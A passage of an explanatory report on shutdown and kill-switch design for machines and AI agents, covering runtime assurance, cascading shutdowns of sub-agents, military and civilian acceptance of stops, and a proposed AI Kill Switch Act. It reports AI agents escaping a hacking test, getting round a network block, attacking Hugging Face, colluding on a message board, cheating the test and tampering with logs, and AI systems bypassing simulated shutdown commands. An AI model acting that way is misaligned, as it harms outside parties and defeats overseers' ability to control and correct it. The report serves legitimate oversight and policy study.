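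A second switch greatly reduces the risk of a failed shutdown if the two switches fail independently. If either switch can stop the system, and technicians test both once a year, the probability that both fail is about (0.01 × 1)² ÷ 3, or 1 in 30,000. If 5% of faults affect both switches at once, the probability rises to about 1 in 3,600, and those shared faults account for nearly 90% of the remaining risk. A different kind of switch would then help more than a third copy of the same one.

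The person or program that triggers the switch can fail too. If a supervisor misses one emergency in ten and the switch fails once in 200, shutdown fails about 10.5% of the time. A perfect switch would reduce that only to 10%. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt running systems, describes an extreme case. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

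### Handing control to something simpler

Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, can't simply switch off. With runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simpler one before the system gets into a position it can't recover from.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known design, called Simplex. It has three main parts:

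1. The complex controller normally runs the system. It may be a neural network, elaborate software or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. The monitor checks whether the system is about to break a safety rule.
3. The safety controller can do much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.

The monitor has to hand control to the safety controller while it can still rescue the system. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the conditions in which the controller can always do this the "recovery region". For the quarry truck, the region depends on how far the truck travels before it stops. At 10 metres a second, it travels 5 metres during the half-second of sensing and another 10 metres during the two seconds of braking. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the truck can also travel 1 metre between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes when the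 truck is 16 metres from the edge. At twice the speed, the distance is 52 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

An error in these figures can make the shutdown fail. If rain halves the braking force, the truck needs 26 metres to stop even at the lower speed, so a monitor that assumes dry ground hands over control 10 metres too late. Engineers can prove that the monitor follows its rule without proving that the rule fits the weather. They can allow for the worst conditions, but the safety controller will then interrupt many safe trips.

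The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. According to *Certified Control*, it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one, which is based on the older 747's control laws and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

Even the simpler controller can be difficult to verify, so some designs check its plans during operation instead. Before the complex controller's next command takes effect, the system calculates whether the backup could still reach safety afterwards. If so, it stores that backup plan and allows the command. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that this method keeps a system safe even when nobody has verified either controller in advance. They applied it to teams of robots and to groups of F-16s flown by neural networks.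 The F-16s did not collide, although the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

A proof applies only to the mathematical model of the aircraft, so it can't replace flight tests. The closest example with flight-test results is Auto GCAS, the F-16 ground-avoidance system, where the pilot is the complex controller. It completed 1,670 test fly-ups without a failure, which is good evidence for the method where engineers know the physics well.

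An AI agent that handles e-mail has no equivalent of a braking distance, so it is harder to tell when recovery is about to become impossible. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller does not have to match what the advanced one can do, so the fallback can be very modest. For an agent that is replacing a database, the fallback might be a short program that restores the old copy and accepts no further commands.

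The monitor can be simple too. Lu notes that a network rule can block an agent's internet access without analyzing what the agent is planning. Lu acknowledges that some safety conditions are hard to check. A program can verify that a message stayed inside the company, but it could not easily verify that the message was not misleading.

### Agents that start other agents

A stop command may reach one program and miss the work that program has started elsewhere. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a supervising agent that launches sub-agents and is then shut down, while the sub-agents continue without anyone in charge. They recommend three safeguards:

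- A shutdown order should pass from each agent to all the agents it has started.
- Every agent should have a time limit, so that it stops by itself if the order never arrives.
- The platform should cap the number of agents, their requests and the computing resources they use.

The safeguards work best together. Suppose an agent starts four sub-agents, each of those starts four, and each of those starts four more, making 84 in all. If the shutdown order fails to pass from one agent to the next 5% of the time, about 11 will keep running. A one-hour time limit stops them within the hour, provided that any new agents they start inherit the time remaining instead of getting a fresh hour. If the platform also limits the whole group to 60 requests a minute, they can make at most 3,600 before they stop.

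In Lu's design, the testing environment records every task an agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions it uses. A shutdown controller works through this record, cancelling tasks and withdrawing access, so the shutdown doesn't rely on agents to pass the order along. The agents must not be able to alter the record or the controller. This matters because AI systems in controlled experiments have altered or bypassed simulated shutdown commands, according to an NDTV Profit article that draws on Bloomberg's coverage.

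The order of the steps can also matter. An agent may have set up a program that starts a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that program before stopping the agent, or the task will start. If people depend on a service the agent runs, a trusted replacement has to take over before the controller stops the agent.

After the shutdown, a separate verifier checks for running programs, waiting tasks and permissions that still work. Lu wants urgent stops to go ahead without waiting for this check. Saved instructions or changed settings could also restart the activity, so somebody must review them before testing resumes. The main weakness is that if the record is incomplete, the company may have to stop everything that might be connected, including unrelated work. Tomašev and colleagues would also let overseers stop a single action instead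 of the agent's whole run, so a false trip would interrupt less work.

Few organisations seem to have this equipment. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. When a stop had been possible but nobody made one, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational and economic harms mostly lacked the legal authority. People probably stop AI systems more often than the 80% figure suggests, because an agent stopped in time may cause no harm and never appear in a list of incidents.

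### Copies on other people's hardware

A company can shut down only what it controls. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It could do this because it had not released the models for others to download. If a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't shut that copy down. Only the person running it, or a company that supplies the computers or network connection, can do that.

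Even a contained agent can have effects outside the organisation that runs it. Lu notes that a shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information that has already left. Passing the shutdown order to sub-agents also fails at the organisation's boundary, because another company's agents need not obey it. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish between systems governed by one organisation, systems governed by several under shared rules, and systems on the open internet, where nobody has authority over every agent.

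A kill switch is also not enough if the owner doesn't know what its agents are doing. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez therefore proposes a duty to keep a means of stopping an agent at each place where it can be halted, and an emergency power to order the companies that run the infrastructure to stop it.

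### What a better shutdown is worth

A company can use the probability of failure on demand to estimate how much to spend on a more reliable shutdown. Suppose its system needs an emergency stop once every ten years, and a failed stop would cost $50 million. If the system is tested every five years and the probability of failure on demand is 0.025, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.025 × $50 million = $125,000 a year. Yearly tests reduce this to $25,000, so the extra tests are worth up to $100,000 a year. The forecast savings from the F-16 system are based on the same kind of comparison between a safeguard's price and the losses it prevents.

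Armed forces' spending on making these machines safe is much harder to find. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems (Department of Defense, *Defense Budget Overview*, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that this included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for vessels on the water and $210 million for ground vehicles. These figures are divided by where the machines operate, so they don't show how much pays for safety. The request was also spread over 348 budget lines (Sherman, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, 2025), so an outsider would have to search hundreds of documents for the cost of testing.

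For fiscal year 2027, the renamed Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance, in five parts:

| Part | Request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | Buying unmanned systems |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | Defending more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Supplying autonomous systems under attack |
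| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software, control and integration |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

DefenseScoop (2026) compares the $53.6 billion request with the previous year's $13.4 billion, but the new total includes counter-drone systems and logistics. Without those, the request is about $25.7 billion, which is nearly twice the previous year's rather than four times. Even then, the two figures may not cover the same categories.

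None of the five parts is for safety assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Only the description of collaborative autonomy mentions test activities, and it combines them with development. Other parts may include funding for tests that their descriptions don't mention, and further details are classified. The $4.5 billion therefore can't be used to estimate spending on testing, much less on shutdown equipment.

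Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, up from $225.9 million, and described the group as an office that helps test and evaluate systems. The request is probably not mainly for testing, because it appears to cover largely the same money as Drone Dominance, most of which would go on buying equipment, supplying it and defending against enemy drones.

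Congress may also approve far less. In October 2026, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reported that lawmakers had not approved the special spending package meant to supply the money. The House had proposed $60 billion for the whole defence package, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, compared with the $350 billion requested. A Senate bill included $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems through the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*. About $3 billion of that was additional money for the working group.

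None of the estimates of world spending on the safety of autonomous weapons has a traceable source. The world total is unknown, as is the share of military autonomy budgets spent on testing shutdowns, and neither can be worked out from the US requests. Even a reliable spending figure would not show how often the equipment works.

The timing of the money matters as well as the amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady yearly increases, not just "one-time infusions of cash". Shutdown equipment also needs steady funding because hidden faults accumulate if its owners stop paying for regular tests.

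## Whether armed forces accept shutdown restrictions

Regular tests are worthwhile only if soldiers leave the shutdown device connected. Whether they do depends a good deal on whom it protects and who controls it. Pilots came to accept a device that saves their own lives, and armed forces readily promise in their policies that commanders will be able to stop their own weapons. They have been much less willing to accept a shutdown that a treaty, a supplier or another state imposes on them.

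### Pilots and the ground-avoidance system

The F-16's Auto GCAS system takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, a society of air accident investigators, the system met "fierce resistance from the pilot community" even though it might save their lives. Pilots can switch it off, so it could save few of them unless they trusted it.

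Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. Earlier devices only warned pilots that they were too close to the ground. Those warnings were often false, and they could not help a pilot who had blacked out.

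The designers had measured how late the system must act to avoid annoying a pilot. Test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The designers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget". It begins when an automatic recovery would no longer seem like interference to the pilot, and it ends at the last moment when the jet's hardest recovery would still clear the ground.

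Suppose the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds and the jet is flying straight at a hillside at 250 metres a second. If the map or the jet's estimated position could be wrong by 100 metres, the system has to allow 0.4 seconds for that error, leaving 1.1 seconds for other delays and uncertainties. An error of 400 metres would require 1.6 seconds, which is more than the whole budget, so the system would have to either annoy the pilot or risk hitting the hill. Better sensing therefore makes the system safer and easier to accept.

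The pilots also liked the manoeuvre because the Air Force had trained them to recover the same way. Two arrowheads on the display move towards each other as the ground gets closer, and the pilots said these helped them anticipate when the system would act.

The test pilots were unusual because they had seen the system work many times. Several of the researchers also came from organisations that had developed or tested it. A later survey covered 142 pilots in ordinary F-16 units, only 17 of whom (about 12%) had experienced an activation. Most of the others must have based their opinions on briefings, the display and what colleagues told them. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), which analysed the survey answers, found that pilots who thought the system useful were much more likely to use it. The effect may run both ways, because pilots who use a system have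 more chances to find it useful.

The Air Force also planned a four-year study of pilots in operational units. Its programme officer, Benjamin Knott, said in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* that understanding how operators respond was "as important as the operation of the technology itself". Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, after the first year of interviews, that pilots generally received the system well. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, tended to blame faults on hardware, and trusted the system more as it saved lives.

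Pilots can also trust such a system too much. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who expect a rescue may fly more aggressively and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. Ho and colleagues found that this display could change how pilots fly on operations. Interviews and questionnaires can't show how often that happens, or how often pilots turn the system off.

The pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS is weak evidence that armed forces would accept shutdowns of weapons, because Auto GCAS saves the person it overrules. If a commander's drones stop during an attack, the commander may lose soldiers, while the people saved may be civilians the commander never sees.

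### Stops that commanders control

Armed forces readily promise to keep the power to stop their own weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires AI systems to come with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It also requires something close to an automatic shutdown trigger. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from its operator.

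The directive makes approval easier for some weapons that an operator can stop. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before full development and again before the military fields them. A weapon can skip this review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only equipment, and it defends a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent, but the waiver doesn't remove the basic duty to design for human judgement.

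More than 50 states have endorsed a similar promise in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". It is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

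These promises restrict commanders little, because the military that owns a weapon decides when to stop it. Neither text sets a time limit for the stop to take effect. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the Pentagon decides what level is unacceptable. The directive also defines minimising failures as keeping unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives".

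The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the US defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the policy directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions instead of a complete rewrite. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since.

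The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a new chapter on the future that anticipates a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The stated reason is that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

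The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter was describing a possible future. If the military makes the change, attacks will go ahead unless the person monitoring them steps in, so the power to stop them will matter more. But the doctrine's main argument for the change is that there will be less time to step in.

### Codes on nuclear weapons

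In 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft ready to take off. In some places, little more than one American sentry with a rifle prevented the allied crew from leaving with a bomb. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory who travelled with the committee, promoted an engineer's idea for a lock inside the weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

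The device, a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. It isn't a kill switch, because it can't stop a weapon that has already been unlocked and launched. If the code doesn't arrive, perhaps because an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds it, the weapon stays useless, whereas an attack that a supervisor must step in to stop will continue if the supervisor can't act. Commanders whose main task was to retaliate after a surprise attack had good reason to worry that their weapons would stay locked.

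Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range nuclear missiles, may have bypassed the restriction. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros. He recalled that crews had a checklist for making sure the panel showed only zeros, and said that real codes came into use only in 1977. In 2014, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

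The public record doesn't settle the dispute. Blair had worked with the equipment, but he was writing some thirty years later. The Air Force, which had the records, also had a reputation to protect. If Blair was right, the Air Force installed a restriction its political leaders wanted and then made it ineffective, and an inspector who checked only that the locks were in place would have found nothing wrong.

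Britain's Royal Navy openly refused this kind of restriction. According to documents the BBC reported in 2007, the Navy argued in the 1960s that it would be wrong to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders. Some of the resistance, then, came from officers who saw a lock controlled by someone else as a sign of distrust, rather than from concerns about speed or reliability.

### Mines and torpedoes that disarm themselves

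States have accepted some international rules on automatic shutdown. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking neutral ships after the fighting ended, and in 1907 a conference at The Hague agreed three rules:

- A mine without an anchor must become harmless within an hour of its layer losing control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
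- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

Navies had their own reasons to agree, since a drifting mine or a spent torpedo can sink its own side's ships. The convention also had large gaps. States without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in a war had joined. Russia, which had laid many of the mines in the recent war, did not sign.

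Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits how long some anti-personnel mines can stay active. The limits cover mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery, and those it lays by hand outside marked and guarded areas. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable most of the rest, usually when a battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

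If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable at least 99% of the mines that failed to destroy themselves. This resembles the calculation for two independent switches, except that the treaty sets the required result and lets each state decide how to achieve it. States that couldn't comply immediately had up to nine years to make their older mines comply.

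A shutdown timer suits an army better than most restrictions. It needs no signal, so an enemy can't trigger it by jamming. A timer on a landmine also helps the army because it may want to cross the same ground itself after a month. But the timer doesn't protect a child who steps on the mine while it is live. A timer on an autonomous weapon would likewise limit how long a faulty weapon could keep attacking, but it wouldn't prevent the first wrong attack.

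A stricter treaty has held up less well under threat. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines altogether, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined when an invasion seemed unlikely, but all five decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine and an attack on them seemed possible.

### The Geneva talks

States are discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention that produced the rules on mine timers. In 2023, an expert group that included the United States and Russia agreed that states should, when necessary, limit how long, where and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates. A weapon could enforce these limits with a timer, a geofence and a cap on attacks. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that, before the review conference in November 2026, the group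 also agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether they would be binding.

The conference couldn't settle that question either. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any of the 128 members could have blocked a decision, since all of them have to agree.

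InfoCom, a Greek news site, reported that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to several formal meetings being cancelled, and that on the last night the negotiators argued for hours over a few words, finishing after four in the morning. The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

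Most governments want to go further. According to Anews, the ICRC pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. But the committee's votes aren't binding, and the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva include some of the largest makers of these weapons. Ukraine evidently doesn't regard every international limit as a threat, even though the country depends on autonomous drones in a war for its survival. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

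One serious argument against restrictions, long made by the United States and Russia, is that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Another is that a software limit would be as hard to verify as the proposed battlefield circuit breaker, so it could help the side that cheats.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Supporters of the Ottawa Convention took that route in 1997. Such a process would probably produce a stronger treaty, but its main opponents could ignore it, and it would bind few of the countries whose weapons worry its supporters. The treaty might still influence countries that don't join, since armies that fight alongside allies have to take account of their allies' legal duties.

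### Drones that keep going under jamming

The war in Ukraine has shown how damaging a stop can be when an enemy can cause it. Both sides jam the radio links to small attack drones, and pilots often lose the video feed in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Engineers have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack without a link.

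Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures are rough and come largely from people involved in developing and using the drones. If they are roughly right, an army that needs 30 hits must launch about 200 ordinary drones (at a 15% hit rate) but only 40 that can finish an attack without a link (at 75%). An army that required every drone to abort when it lost contact would lose most of that advantage wherever the enemy had a jammer.

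But the pilot gives up the power to call off the attack, and without the video feed may not see a civilian car pull up beside the target. A shorter flight without a link reduces the risk, since less can change in three seconds than in three minutes. An army could therefore limit how long an attack can continue without contact, allowing the final dive but not a long search for another target.

Both armies also get around jamming while keeping a person in control, by using drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, often for 10 kilometres or more. Jammers can't interrupt the fibre, so the pilot has a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees. Soldiers have still adopted these drones in large numbers, because they get through and not because they are easier to call off. Soldiers are clearly willing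 to use a weapon that they can stop, as long as this doesn't let the enemy stop it.

### A supplier's limits

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the military could use the company's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the declaration in court.

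Anthropic's dispute with the government was about the terms of use for its model, not a shutdown device. But the government's lawyers soon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch or back door that would let it do this.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw halfway through. Its officials also argued that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its product fails. Refusing a use before signing a contract is far less dangerous than cutting off a system in use, because the military has time to find another supplier. Treating both as the same threat discourages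 suppliers from warning customers about their products' limits.

Governments have similar worries about one another. In 2025, politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. But the buyers depend on American software updates and spare parts, so the United States could ground much of a fleet over months by withholding them. Allies worry about this even though the United States has never used their dependence against them, because they can't know what a future US government would do.

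### When armed forces have agreed

| Restriction | Who controls the stop | Could an enemy exploit it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | Onboard computer, with a pilot override | Hardly | Resistance, then general acceptance |
| Power to deactivate one's own weapons | The force's own operators | By jamming or hacking | Accepted in US policy |
| Codes on nuclear weapons | Leaders above the crew | By cutting off the codes | Accepted on a president's order; use disputed |
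| Mines that disarm themselves | A timer | No | Accepted by treaty, with up to nine years' delay |
| Destruct devices on nuclear missiles | National leaders | With stolen codes | Refused |
| Abort on lost link, for attack drones | The state of the radio link | Easily, by jamming | Engineers designed around it |
| Supplier's limits on military AI | The supplier | Hardly | Refused by the Pentagon |

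An enemy's ability to exploit a stop explains much of this pattern, but who has the authority to impose a restriction seems to matter too. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms because an outsider had set them, although an enemy could hardly have exploited them. The military installed locks on nuclear weapons because a president ordered it to, even though an enemy could exploit the locks by destroying the headquarters that held the codes.

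Acceptance also depends on how much a restriction interferes with missions. The F-16's designers worked for years to make its interventions rare and brief, and a mine timer usually runs out after the mine has served its purpose. States may have agreed to these restrictions mainly because they interfered so little. Seven cases are too few to separate this explanation from the possibility that states accept restrictions an enemy can't exploit, since the same restrictions tend to meet both conditions.

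An agreement on how autonomous systems should behave near another country's forces fits these conditions. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of collisions and near misses between their ships. It required captains to keep clear of one another and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or give either side control over the other's ships.

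Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For instance, two navies might program their uncrewed boats to slow down and turn away when they come within a kilometre of the other side's ships. Each navy would keep control of its own trigger and could check by radar whether the other's boats had turned away, without inspecting any software.

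An opponent could exploit this rule by sailing straight at an uncrewed boat to drive it out of an area. The navies could reduce the problem by having the boat turn away only once and then hold its position until a person took over. The 1972 agreement was meant to prevent accidents between countries at peace. In a war, a navy would have little reason to let its boats give way to the enemy, so such an agreement could help prevent a flash war but probably couldn't stop one that had already started.

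## Whether companies and civilian operators accept shutdown restrictions

Most companies have no enemy that would exploit a shutdown, so they lack the armed forces' best reason for refusing one. They still disconnect safety devices, usually because the devices interrupt work or wake people unnecessarily.

### Alarms that people switch off

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig, in the Gulf of Mexico, had a general alarm that could sound automatically when sensors detected fire or gas. On the night of 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, and eleven people died. The alarm had not sounded automatically because the crew had set it to "inhibited", which meant that warnings appeared on a panel on the bridge and someone there had to decide whether to sound the alarm. The bridge crew saw the gas warnings but did not sound it until after the first explosion.

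Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator that managers hadn't wanted false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He also said that a system meant to shut down the driller's cabin if gas got in had been bypassed. He said a supervisor had told him that it had been like that for five years and that the company's whole fleet did the same. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the alarm setting was deliberate and followed normal maritime practice. In its 2011 report, the Coast Guard listed bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's failings, along with a lack of training in when and how to shut down the engines.

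An earlier alarm might not have saved the eleven who died, most of whom were working close to the well. But inhibiting the automatic alarm left the decision to trigger it to people who were poorly prepared to make it. The managers had a real problem, since a crew woken by false alarms every night may start ignoring them. They could have repaired the sensors, or suspended the alarm for a few hours at a time, as Herrmann suggests for truck brakes.

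Bypassing is common in factories too. In 2006, Germany's industrial accident insurers published a survey estimating that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. Many of these devices stop a machine when someone opens a guard, which is a nuisance to a worker who has to clear a jam every few minutes. The figure is based on respondents' judgement, and it may not apply to oil rigs or chemical plants, where staff often need a permit to bypass a trip.

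### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, gives these dates:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
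| 5 July | A second alert, after agents overload an internal service | Staff take the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | A third alert | Staff investigate |
| 20 July | Staff find the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI stops the tests |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

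OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the June alert. That was 12 days after the agents regained internet access and a week after the intrusion ended. One copy of a related model kept running until 29 July. According to OpenAI, people ordered the stops after software raised the alarms. A network control blocked one agent, but the agent found a way around it.

The staff had weeks, which was enough time to react, but on 27 June they looked at a correct warning and decided against a shutdown. Their decision is easier to understand because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A standing rule to halt any test whose agents reach the internet without permission would have spared the on-call staff a difficult judgement.

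The restart may have done as much harm as the June decision. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, and staff spent two days closing the gaps they had found. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were helping one another through an improvised message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

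Outside investigators examined only part of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a total of six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board, and that they had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They later tried to tamper with logs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their investigation is no check on OpenAI's account of the June decision or the final shutdown.

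As on the Deepwater Horizon, people had deliberately switched off some of the protection. OpenAI disables certain safeguards in these tests to measure everything a model can do. It later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident, and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI could have left a monitor like this running, with the power to halt the test, without making the model refuse the tasks. Whether researchers would have tolerated it depends on how often it would also have halted harmless tests, which those records can't show.

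### Pauses the developers chose

OpenAI then stopped other work as well as the tests. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in late August that the company was still pausing some work on its models and had delayed its next model, Astra.

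Anthropic had also found that its models broke into real systems during tests. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted hacking tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop despite competition. Both companies gave up working time while their rivals carried on. But each paused only after its agents had attacked somebody, and each decided for itself what to pause, for how long, and when it was safe to restart. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after disclosing more incidents, and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI may have restarted too early in August, as it had on 7 July, although a new fault could also explain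 the second pause.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed taking part of this decision away from the companies. Their *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced on 23 July 2026, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

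A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the whole system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to use these powers after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

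- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
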